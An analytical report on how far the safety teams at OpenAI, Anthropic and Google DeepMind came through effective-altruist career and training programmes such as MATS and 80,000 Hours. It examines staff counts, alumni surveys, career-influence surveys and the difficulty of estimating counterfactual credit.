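# How much the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind owe to effective altruist career and training programmes

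## The labs, the programmes and the question of credit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the three leading frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three employ people to keep those models safe. Many of these people entered the field through career advice, courses, fellowships or grants with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good and treats AI risk as a leading cause. Whether the labs' safety teams owe their staff, their quality or even their existence to these programmes depends on what would have happened without the programmes, which cannot be determined by counting graduates.

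### Safety work and capabilities work

A safety team is a group of lab staff working mainly on alignment, interpretability, dangerous-capability testing or related safeguards. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its outputs. Testers check whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Engineers build the monitors and filters applied to a model in use. Anthropic, for example, has an Alignment Science team under Ethan Perez, an Alignment Training team under Sara Price and an Alignment Stress-Testing team under Evan Hubinger, who came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit.

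Capabilities work is work whose main aim is to make AI systems more powerful. The clearest case is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Because the definition depends on aim more than method, a single result can serve both safety and capabilities. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer, failed to deliver alignment but greatly improved performance. Whether they failed is contestable, but it is much harder to dispute that they serve both purposes, and people who run the programmes discuss this openly. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd,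 who co-directs the MATS fellowship, described the field's main strategy as building an AI system that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities research. An AI that can do alignment research is also a strong AI researcher, so the staff who build one are doing both safety and capabilities work.

### Effective altruism

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The movement's standard example of good giving was the malaria net. AI became a leading cause later, on the argument that advanced systems might destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to keep them obedient to human instructions and values. Forlini reports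 that many adherents then went to work at the three labs, often on safety, because they believed in both the technology's promise and its danger.

People inside and outside the movement disagree about how far it is now an AI movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. Davis finds the reverse at the largest EA-linked funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), where nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, most of it AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Both can be right, since Robinson was speaking of the whole movement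 over many years and Davis of one funder in one year. Davis also used a database whose total is lower than the more than $1 billion reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Effective altruism has no leader and no agreed test of membership, so counting the effective altruists on safety teams is a poor basis for an estimate. eNCA describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a key figure in the movement's early days, but he now distances himself from it. Taking part in a programme, however, leaves a dated record. Programme participants and effective altruists overlap only partly, since some fellows may not share the movement's views and some convinced effective altruists may never have applied to a fellowship.

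### From student group to job

A talent programme is any organised effort to move people into AI safety work. The programmes form a rough sequence, though few people go through all of them and some join partway.

Students often start on the path to AI safety work through a university group. One Harvard freshman received a copy of *The Precipice*, Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. The student then attended a long workshop in California and an interpretability bootcamp, ran Harvard's student AI safety team for a time, and eventually took a job at OpenAI after several people urged it.

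80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that came out of effective altruism, reaches people at this stage and later ones. It publishes a career guide and a podcast, advises people individually, runs a job board and headhunts for particular roles. It has ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016. In 2025 it focused its new effort on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, which it thought plausible by 2030. At the same time, it warned that people can do a lot of accidental harm in some roles, and gave work at an AI company as an example.

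Many people then take an introductory course. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and ran its first AI safety course in 2022 for 400 participants. It trained 3,500 people in 2024, and more than 10,000 have taken its courses. It also runs in-person programmes and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects.

A fellowship is a much larger commitment for both sides. MATS, the largest in AI safety research, pairs early-career researchers with mentors, many of them lab staff. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers twelve weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and more than 80% of applicants get one. The groups on MATS's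 *Summer 2026* page include Anthropic's Alignment Science team, so a fellow may spend a summer working with people who could later hire them. That helps explain why labs recruit from the programme, but it also means that the labs' own staff provide part of what a fellow gains there.

The labs also have their own entry routes. Anthropic runs a fellows programme for new researchers, and past fellows worked on Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. In November 2026 Anthropic was also taking applications for a residency aimed at professors, technical founders and senior engineers, which paid the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and did not require a background in machine learning. Someone who joined a lab through MATS in 2026 might otherwise have joined through one of these programmes.

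### Who pays, and on what scale

Coefficient Giving funds most of the chain of career and training programmes. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its capacity-building team, which works to increase the number of talented people trying to prevent global catastrophes, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, with AI as its main focus. The team's grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several university groups. Coefficient Giving's separate technical AI safety team gave $157 million in the same year, up from $46 million in 2024, so the funder was spending about as much on the supply of people as on technical safety research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, the charity had received about £45 million by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving.

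Davis sees such figures as a sign of a movement that passes money around a self-selecting community of its own researchers and activists. Whether or not that is a fair judgement on its charity, it matters for the evidence, because much of the data on what the programmes achieve comes from the programmes themselves or their funder, and both have a stake in the answer.

MATS has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving says that in 2019 it made its first grant, of $250,000, to the student side project that later became MATS, and that the programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. MATS dates its own start to late 2021. It had supported 446 fellows by early 2026. In late summer it reported 631 alumni, after a summer cohort of about 120, and it has moved to three fellowships a year. Any 2024 or 2025 figure for the share of lab staff who came through MATS therefore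 describes a much smaller programme than today's.

### Four claims about credit

People who discuss this record tend to slide between four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that a member of staff passed through a programme. Coefficient Giving makes this claim when it writes that MATS alumni account for "a meaningful portion of safety staff" at some of the biggest companies. Comparing a list of staff with a list of alumni is enough to check it. But it could be true even if the programme made no difference. If effective altruists went to the labs out of conviction, as Forlini describes, some of them would presumably have got there without a fellowship.

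The claim that the person would not have come without the programme is much stronger. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and we can observe only what happened. A good outcome may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from whom a programme admits and not from what it does for them. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. By MATS's own account, a language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, roughly 600 of the rest advanced to the mentors' stage, and the mentors' rankings decided who received one of about 120 offers. People who get through that process would do well in many settings. One way to address this problem is to follow near-miss applicants, whom a programme narrowly rejected, and compare them with people it narrowly admitted. A programme may also bring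 forward by two years a move that someone was going to make anyway, which has some value, though less than a whole career.

Even if the person would have stayed away without the programme, the lab would still have had a vacancy and other candidates for it. If an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken the job, which is known as displacement, the hire adds little to the team, however much the programme did for the person hired. To credit the programme with strengthening the team, we would also have to show that the job would otherwise have gone to someone worse or stayed empty. That depends on how labs hire. A lab that takes everyone above a certain standard gains a researcher whenever a programme produces one who meets it. A lab with a fixed number of posts and many strong applicants gains only the difference between the person it hired and the next-best candidate.

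The boldest claim is that the safety teams would not have existed without effective altruism. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom AFP interviewed at an EA conference, gave eNCA a very broad version of it, saying that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously even today. Coefficient Giving says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field". The relevant evidence is historical and concerns founders, early money and the spread of an argument, so data on applicants have little bearing on the claim. It is also independent of the other claims. If the movement caused a lab to set up a safety team, it deserves some credit for the work of everyone on that team, including those who have never heard of MATS. But the presence of many former fellows on a team does not prove that the movement caused the lab to create it.

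An invented example shows how far apart these claims can be. Suppose a safety team has 100 people, 40 of whom went through a programme. If 30 of the 40 would have joined the team anyway, the programmes brought in ten. If the lab would have filled seven of those ten jobs equally well from its other applicants, the team is better off by three hires. A supporter who says the programmes trained 40% of the team and a sceptic who says they account for 3% of it would both be right. If the team would not exist without the movement, credit for all 100 people is in dispute.

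### Who wants to know

Funders have the most practical interest in the answer, because money spent training a researcher whom a lab would have found anyway could have paid for research directly. About $150 million a year goes to training and about the same to research. Defenders of effective altruism want the answer because the movement now puts most of its emphasis on AI safety, and the staffing of the labs is among its most visible results.

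David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to effective altruism's influence on regulation and has called the organisations around the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as eNCA reports. Other critics complain that effective altruists supplied staff to the companies whose products they feared. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are now too entangled with the AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead.

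The complaint about staffing and the defence of EA's record both assume that the programmes changed who works at the labs. If most safety staff would have joined anyway, the movement deserves less credit for their work and less blame for sending them there. Williams's charge depends less on this assumption, because a movement whose members work at the AI companies has a reason to go easy on those companies, whether or not its programmes led to the hiring.

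## Counting the safety staff who came through the programmes

The most modest claim is that members of a safety team passed through a talent programme, and checking it requires dividing the number who did by the size of the team. No lab, programme or outside researcher appears to have published that fraction for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Rough estimates of team size exist, but those for OpenAI differ more than tenfold. Programmes' job figures for their alumni combine the three labs with other employers. This material is enough to show how to do the count, how uncertain the answer is at present, and which of the percentages in circulation measure something else.

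### How many safety staff the labs have

The labs publish little about how many people they employ on safety, so most estimates come from outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measurements of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power, but not of how many safety staff it employs.

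The largest recent estimate comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Mentat puts roughly 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers are right, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them in March 2026. Mentat also criticises the tally for not defining a safety role, so it may combine alignment researchers with policy staff and with trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abusive users and harmful content.

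An independent count from September 2025 was much lower, at the equivalent of about 40 full-time staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its compiler estimated how many people worked on each lab's research agenda and published work, and included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. When a reader objected that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed too low, the compiler agreed that they might be, since both labs had grown quickly and many of their staff might work on safety part of the time.

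| Date | What the figure covers | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Alignment and frontier safety teams | – | – | 30–50 |
| September 2025 | Full-time technical safety and interpretability | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| March 2026 | "Safety", undefined (Olson, as reported by Mentat) | about 200 | about 170, together with Google DeepMind | about 170, together with Anthropic |

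OpenAI cannot plausibly have gone from 15 safety staff to 200 in six months, so most of that gap must come from differences in method and definition. Definition matters even when a team counts its own members. In 2024 Google DeepMind's safety researchers said that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible for their alignment and frontier safety teams, depending on where one drew the boundary. Even 50 left out colleagues working on present-day harms and on adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave). The teams had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so a figure could go out of date within months.

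The boundary has since become harder to draw. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the lab's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah leads, did much of the company's frontier safety work in 2024, assessing severe risks from new models and preparing safeguards. By July 2026 a huge number of teams across Google shared that work, and the safety team's own alignment researchers worked closely with the people who build Gemini, Google's main AI model. An engineer on a Gemini team who spends three months installing a safety monitor is doing safety work, but would not appear on a list of the safety team. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a directory entry on the lab, also includes a mitigations team that bans accounts and trains models to refuse requests, which a count of alignment researchers would leave out.

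There is a similar choice to make for Anthropic, which lists separate research teams for alignment, interpretability, societal impacts and "frontier red team" work (stress-testing models to find the limits of what they can do). Three of these fit the definition of a safety team used here, but the societal impacts team, which studies how AI affects people individually and collectively, is arguable. The company is also growing so fast that old figures are of little use. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that it had more than 5,000 employees in November 2026, nearly half of the total that Olson gave for all four labs in March. The labs have grown at different rates too. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, noted in a December 2025 summary of an interview with Shah that Google DeepMind was then hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Seven months later Farquhar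 and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, advertised posts in every area of their team's work.

The three labs together have 85 safety staff on the September 2025 count and about 370 on Olson's. If 40 of these people were former fellows, they would make up 47% of the smaller group and 11% of the larger one. A wider definition would probably include a few more former fellows, but presumably not in proportion to the added staff, because people who review banned accounts are unlikely to have done a fellowship in AI safety research.

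Measuring research output is one way around the problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the safety share of each lab's publications, and finds that OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests and is improving, while Google DeepMind is improving slightly. These differences are uncertain because the margins of error overlap or nearly overlap. Published research is also a poor guide to staff numbers. Shah and Farquhar say that most of their team's work on safeguards is unpublished, and so is their recent empirical work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge reach the right answer. A count based on papers could miss the staff who do this work.

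### What counts as coming through a programme

The number of staff who came through a programme also depends on how "came through" is defined. Someone who completed a MATS fellowship clearly qualifies. One advice call with 80,000 Hours, or reading its career guide, is much slighter contact, though for a few people it may have mattered more. Career grants and introductory courses such as BlueDot Impact's fall between these cases. The count could include nearly everyone on some safety teams if reading a website once is enough, but it will be far lower if only completed fellowships qualify.

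Some kinds of contact also leave more evidence than others. Fellowships publish the names of many participants, and people list them on their CVs. Some funders list their grants. Advice calls are private, and nobody records who read an article. A count from public sources will therefore find most of the fellows and almost none of the people whom 80,000 Hours advised, and a reader could easily conclude that MATS mattered more when its participants were just easier to find. A single total hides this problem, so it is better to give separate figures for completed fellowships, for grants and courses, and for advice and reading, and to take the last from a survey.

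Some people with strong ties to the movement never went through a programme. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith describes leaving the movement's largest funder, where he had worked full time since 2019, to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He might not appear on any list of fellows. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many came from effective altruism. Anthropic and MATS both began in 2021, so few of Anthropic's earliest employees can have come through MATS.

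A programme can have helped someone get a job at a lab only if they took part before the lab hired them. Lab staff teach at MATS, speak at courses and sometimes receive grants, so their names can first appear on a programme's website years after they started work.

### Matching the names

Once both definitions are settled, the researcher picks a date and lists the people on the safety team on that date, using author lists on the lab's safety papers, team pages and professional profiles. The researcher also lists everyone who took part in the chosen programmes, with dates, and looks for people who appear on both lists. The next step is to check that matching names belong to the same person and remove anyone whose programme came after they were hired. People with no traceable history are recorded as unknown. Counting them as non-participants gives a lower bound, and counting them as participants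 gives an upper bound.

Papers list names and affiliations, but many of their authors are not on the labs' staff. MATS runs a group of projects under Anthropic mentors, and the fellows' work usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Counting every author of such a paper as an Anthropic employee would add fellows to both the staff total and the number who came through a programme, which would inflate the share. The same mistake could inflate Google DeepMind's share, because Shah and Farquhar's team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Affiliations also go out of date when authors change jobs. Two of the Anthropic mentors, Stephen McAleer and Nicholas Carlini, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind respectively, so adding an old count for one lab to a new count for another could include the same person twice.

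Alumni pages have a different weakness, which is that programmes choose whom to feature and have an incentive to pick people with good jobs. An archived version of the MATS website, for example, shows a former fellow's praise of the programme beside the name of his current employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An entry like that is easy to match and probably accurate, but a count requires the complete list of participants, including those who left the field.

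Christopher Clay has gone furthest in building such a list. He examined 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. Of these, 218 came from MATS and 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which trains policy researchers. The rest came from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, IAPS and Tarbell. Some of these seven prepare people for policy or journalism, so their alumni are less likely to join a technical safety team.

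Clay found that 139 of the 647 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship in question and 72 had done one after it, so at least 13 had done both. The 647 people had therefore completed at least 799 fellowships between them, and counting each fellowship as a separate person would overstate the number of people by at least 23%. Within the dataset, the totals for the nine programmes add up to 665, 18 more than 647, probably because some people belong to two of them.

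This matters because each programme reports its own successes. If MATS and another programme each announce how many of Anthropic's researchers they trained, adding the two numbers counts anyone who attended both twice. Among MATS fellows, 15.1% had done another fellowship first and 6.9% did one afterwards. The most common connections on the technical side were with SPAR, which runs part-time research projects, AI Safety Camp, and ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering. Clay was surprised that only 12.4% had done an earlier fellowship, and inferred that the programmes mostly recruit from outside the established network of fellowships. Double counting is therefore a smaller problem than it would be if nearly everyone went through several of them.

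Clay's data do not yet show what share of a lab's safety team came through the fellowships. He has published no table of lab safety staff by employer, and his estimate of how many fellows work at frontier labs excludes those on safety teams. His 218 MATS profiles also cover fewer than half of the fellows MATS had supported by early 2026. He used AI tools to extract the data and made subjective judgements about which jobs counted as AI safety, and he asks readers to treat the employment results as a rough guide. He offers the raw data to researchers on request. Adding each person's lab, team and starting date would take someone a few weeks at most, and would bring researchers much closer to a count of safety staff who came through fellowships.

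### What MATS reports about its alumni

MATS has published more about its alumni's jobs than most programmes. In early and mid-2024 it surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or AI control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

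The 49% comes to about 35 people. A response rate of 46% implies that roughly 157 people received the survey and about 85 did not answer. The true share could therefore have been anywhere from 22%, if none of those 85 worked in alignment or control, to 76%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. People who have done well in the field are probably more inclined to answer a survey from the programme that trained them, so the true share was more likely below 49% than above it.

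The category also covers many employers. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Others described working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or starting a safety company. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at the labs, MATS replied that lab safety staff had generally chosen the alignment and control category. It added that it was separately tracing where each former fellow now worked and would share the results. A complete table, broken down by team, would show how many of each lab's safety staff came through MATS, the largest fellowship in the field.

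MATS has since released less specific figures. When it advertised its ninth programme, it said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and others. No programme has published anything closer to a count by employer, but the total combines the three labs with other organisations, so the number at the labs could be 50 or 150.

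The 80% figure covers only people who finished before 2025, but MATS does not always say so. It included the restriction in one notice for the summer 2026 programme, which it sent to a mailing list. In another, it wrote that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, shortly after stating that it had supported 446 fellows. Multiplying the two numbers gives 357 people, but the narrower wording does not imply that total, because it excludes the most recent fellows, many of whom were still on funded extensions.

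MATS alumni were apparently about as likely to be working on safety in 2024 as in 2026. The 2024 figure of 49% left out independent researchers. Including them brings it to 78%, compared with 80% in 2026, although the later category includes security work and the two may differ in other ways. Independent researchers don't belong in a count of lab staff in any case.

In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors had assessed 56 fellows and thought 41% of them, about 23 people, could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. This was a forecast by people who had just spent months helping those fellows. It suggests that many were employable at the labs, but it doesn't show how many applied, received an offer or accepted one.

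### Why 80% of alumni is not 80% of a team

Defenders of the programmes may be tempted to infer from the 80% that MATS supplies most of the field. The figure describes what share of MATS alumni work in safety. The share of a lab's safety staff who are MATS alumni is a different quantity, and it depends on three other numbers: how many alumni there are, what portion of those in safety jobs work on this particular team, and how large the team is. In symbols,

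share of the team = (A × p × q) ÷ T

where A is the number of alumni, p the share of them in safety jobs, q the share of those safety jobs that are on the team, and T the size of the team.

The share of a fellowship's alumni who work in safety isn't enough to work out what share of a lab's safety team came through the fellowship. Suppose a fellowship has 500 alumni, 400 of whom (80%) work in safety, and a lab's safety team has 200 members. If 10% of those 400 alumni work on the team, they make up 40 of its members, or 20%. If 2.5% do, they make up 10 members, or 5%. If 30% do, they make up 120 members, or 60%.

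A programme can also send a small share of its graduates into safety and still account for a larger share of a team. Suppose a short online course has 10,000 graduates, of whom only 2% work in safety. The course does much worse than the fellowship by the usual measure, but it has 200 graduates in the field. If 60 of them work on the 200-person team from the first case, they make up 30% of it, compared with the fellowship's 20%. Some of the 60 may also be among the fellowship's 40, which would be an example of Clay's overlap.

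MATS has published p, which adds the least uncertainty to the answer. Raising p from 80% to 100% would increase the answer by only a quarter, while q and T could change it many times over. For the three labs together, T ranges from 85 to about 370.

MATS's figure of more than 200 alumni at various employers sets only a very loose limit. If all 200 worked on safety at the three labs, they would make up 54% of Olson's total and more than twice the September 2025 total. The second result is impossible, so the MATS figure and the September total must cover different groups of people. The narrow September count left out many staff, while MATS's 200 includes people at other organisations and may include lab employees who do not work on safety. MATS can therefore look dominant or fairly marginal depending on which total is used, even if both are quoted accurately.

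### An unreliable table of alumni at frontier labs

A web analysis of the survey that MATS sent to its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 includes a table with a "frontier lab" column. The figures in that column range from 50% to 100% of each cohort's respondents. Across the table's nine groups, they add up to about 86 of 106 people, or 81%.

The analysis appears to be an internal MATS document, since it draws on application records and mentors' evaluations that outsiders would not normally have. The overview page, MATS (2026), is marked as generated on 10 May 2026 and has no named author. Notes about automated tests, a software bug caught before the run and something "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding tool did much of the work. That is a reason to check whether the results make sense, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

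These figures do not make sense as a count of jobs. In the same table, about 101 of the 106 respondents are at an AI safety organisation. If 86 were also at a frontier lab, at least 81 people must fall under both headings, though the headings are supposed to be types of current employer. According to the conclusions below the table, 50% to more than 80% of respondents work at a safety nonprofit or company, which matches neither column well. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, a summary from the same set of pages, says only that most respondents work at AI safety organisations and does not mention the labs.

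The clearest sign of a problem in the MATS table is its count for the newest fellows. It lists about 31 of the 33 respondents from the eighth programme, which ran in the summer of 2025, as being at a frontier lab. They answered the survey during the fellowship or within weeks of its end, and most fellows stay on for the funded extension, so it is hard to believe that 94% had already started work at a lab. The label may cover anyone who worked with a mentor at a lab, or the software may have misread a column. Either would explain the numbers better than rapid hiring would.

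Even in a corrected version, some groups would be very small. One has four people and another has six, so one person can move a percentage by up to 25 points. Alumni also chose whether to reply. MATS warns in its overview that those who did are likely to be the engaged and successful ones, and advises treating the survey as an upper bound. The "frontier lab" column should not be used in any estimate until someone at MATS checks it against the original answers.

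### Tracing eleven people at Anthropic

The MATS page on its Anthropic projects provides a small, convenient sample for showing what the matching involves. It has short biographies of eleven Anthropic employees who serve as mentors. They work on alignment, interpretability, AI control, security and model welfare, which is the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. They are not a fair sample of Anthropic's safety staff, because they chose to mentor for MATS and are senior enough to do so. The best sample would be the complete author list of a recent safety paper from each lab, limited to the lab's staff.

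| Person | Earlier career, from the MATS biography | Talent programme mentioned as a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | No |
| Stephen McAleer | PhD in computer science, postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon, OpenAI | No |
| Sam Bowman | Professor at New York University, on leave | No |
| Trenton Bricken | PhD in systems biology at Harvard | No |
| Jack Lindsey | PhD at Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience | No |
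| Fabien Roger | Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit | No |
| Kyle Fish | Co-founded Eleos AI Research and two other organisations | No |
| Ethan Perez, Samuel Marks, Joe Benton, Sara Price | No earlier employer or degree given | No |

None of the eleven biographies mentions taking part in a talent programme, so a count based on them alone would give 0%. A web search for each name with the word "MATS" would find all eleven on this same page, and counting every match as a participant could give 100%. The page lists them as mentors, but a mentor may also have been a fellow. MATS describes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as both.

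An automatic search of biographies for "fellowship", "scholar" or "Redwood" would also wrongly flag Bricken three times. The fellowship in his biography is a graduate award from the US National Science Foundation. MATS used to call its participants scholars, but Bricken was a Robertson Scholar at Duke University. He spent time at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, which is unrelated to Redwood Research, where Roger worked.

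The page gives some history for seven of the eleven people. Five came from academia, another leading lab or both. Roger came from a safety nonprofit, and Fish had co-founded a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems. Any of the seven could still have taken a course, received a grant or had an advice call along the way, because a researcher with a doctorate and several years at a lab will often leave a summer programme out of a four-line biography. For the other four, the page gives no earlier career. None of the eleven might be former participants, or four might be, or in principle more.

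Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, has been an AI safety researcher since 2017, according to Wiblin. MATS began about four years later, so it cannot have brought him into the field. His starting date doesn't show whether he received career advice or a grant before 2017.

Longer CVs and complete alumni lists would fill many of these gaps, but they would not show private advice or informal contact. Asking the staff would be quicker. If ten of 50 people chosen at random from a safety team of 200 said they had done a fellowship, the share for the whole team would probably be between 10% and 30%, which is still a wide range but much narrower than public records allow.

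## What safety staff say influenced their careers

Surveys can show whether a fellowship mattered to the people who did it, which a list of names cannot, but they rely on respondents' memory and candour. Coefficient Giving surveyed people in and around work on catastrophic risks in 2020 and 2023, and 80,000 Hours has surveyed its own users for years. Respondents gave talent programmes a lot of credit each time. Neither organisation appears to have published a separate figure for safety staff at the three labs.

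### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team put its 2023 questions to employees of AI labs, staff of technical, policy and training organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One question asked for the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Bergal works on that team. Some of the most common answers, and some that matter here for being rare, were:

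| Influence | Share naming it in their top four | People |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 11% | 37 |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Coefficient Giving itself, under its old name | 4% | 14 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 2% | 5 |

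MATS received only six mentions (2%), mostly because it was so new. According to Bergal, the answers mainly capture influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting, so they don't show how influential it is now. It is also unsurprising that more people named university groups and 80,000 Hours, since these reach people who are still choosing a career, whereas most MATS applicants have already settled on AI safety. Bergal also thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, while newcomers today more often encounter the subject directly. The same question would probably get a different mix of answers in 2026.

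The 60% is a share of people, not of the credit, so someone who named a partner, a teacher, a novel and a student group counts towards it as much as someone who named four programmes. If all 329 people had named four influences, there would have been 1,316 answers. The common influences that Bergal lists, which include books and blogs as well as programmes, account for 426 of these, about a third. The rest were rarer influences or personal ones, such as a partner or natural curiosity, or may have been left blank.

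### The 2020 survey and its four measures

The earlier survey was smaller and much more detailed. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, it covered about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future and includes much of AI safety. The funder asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people who they expected to do an unusual amount of good in their careers. The advisers looked for people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017 and who knew effective altruism well enough not to find a long, personal questionnaire odd. As a rough standard, an adviser recommending someone should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person from being barred from the field.

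For *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 217 of the 242 people invited took part, and each was paid $200 for probably about three hours' work. A response rate near 90% leaves little room for bias from people who declined, but the choice of whom to invite did bias the sample. Of the respondents, 44% had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in a 2019 survey open to all effective altruists. They had plenty of options, and a lab might well have hired them anyway.

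The funder measured importance in four ways, because it did not trust any one of them:

| Measure | What respondents did | Did they see a list? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Brainstormed about their lives, then chose the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do | No |
| Mentions | Brainstormed; the funder then counted everything that came up | No |
| Impact points | Rated 34 organisations, writings and forums, from −10 for "hindered a lot" to +10 for "helped a lot" | Yes |
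| Top influences | Chose the three most helpful items from the list | Yes |

The ranking changed considerably depending on whether respondents answered from memory or used the list. Local and student groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they used the list. The funder came first or second with the list and thirteenth or fifteenth without it. People who see an organisation's name may start to report how much they like it rather than how much it helped them, and these respondents knew that the funder could see who had written each answer. The 2023 question about top influences offered no list, which made it the better choice.

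The funder also weighted respondents by how much good it expected their careers to do, and calculated every measure with and without the weights. OpenAI ranked much higher in the weighted results, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that OpenAI had helped them. They may have been right, but this counts a job at a lab as an influence on careers, when it is the outcome that the programmes' organisers want credit for.

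Rose found that 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, student and local groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer were consistently near the top on several measures. When people named their largest influences, about 62% of the answers were things like a supportive family or "the EA community", which the funder could not assign to any particular organisation, person, work or forum. Of the credit it could assign, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to individuals the respondents had dealt with directly, 15% to writing and other content, and 10% to groups and forums.

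Of the credit given to groups, 40% to 55% went to the student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. These groups may have been very well run, or they may have attracted students whom AI labs were keen to recruit anyway. The survey cannot separate the two explanations because it included hardly anyone who had attended such a group and then done something else.

### How 80,000 Hours counts the careers it changed

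80,000 Hours says more than 3,000 people have told it that they significantly changed their career plans because of the charity and expect to do more good as a result. It had advised more than 7,500 people one to one by early 2026. The 3,000 figure covers every cause the charity has worked on, and some of those people may never have got the jobs they planned for.

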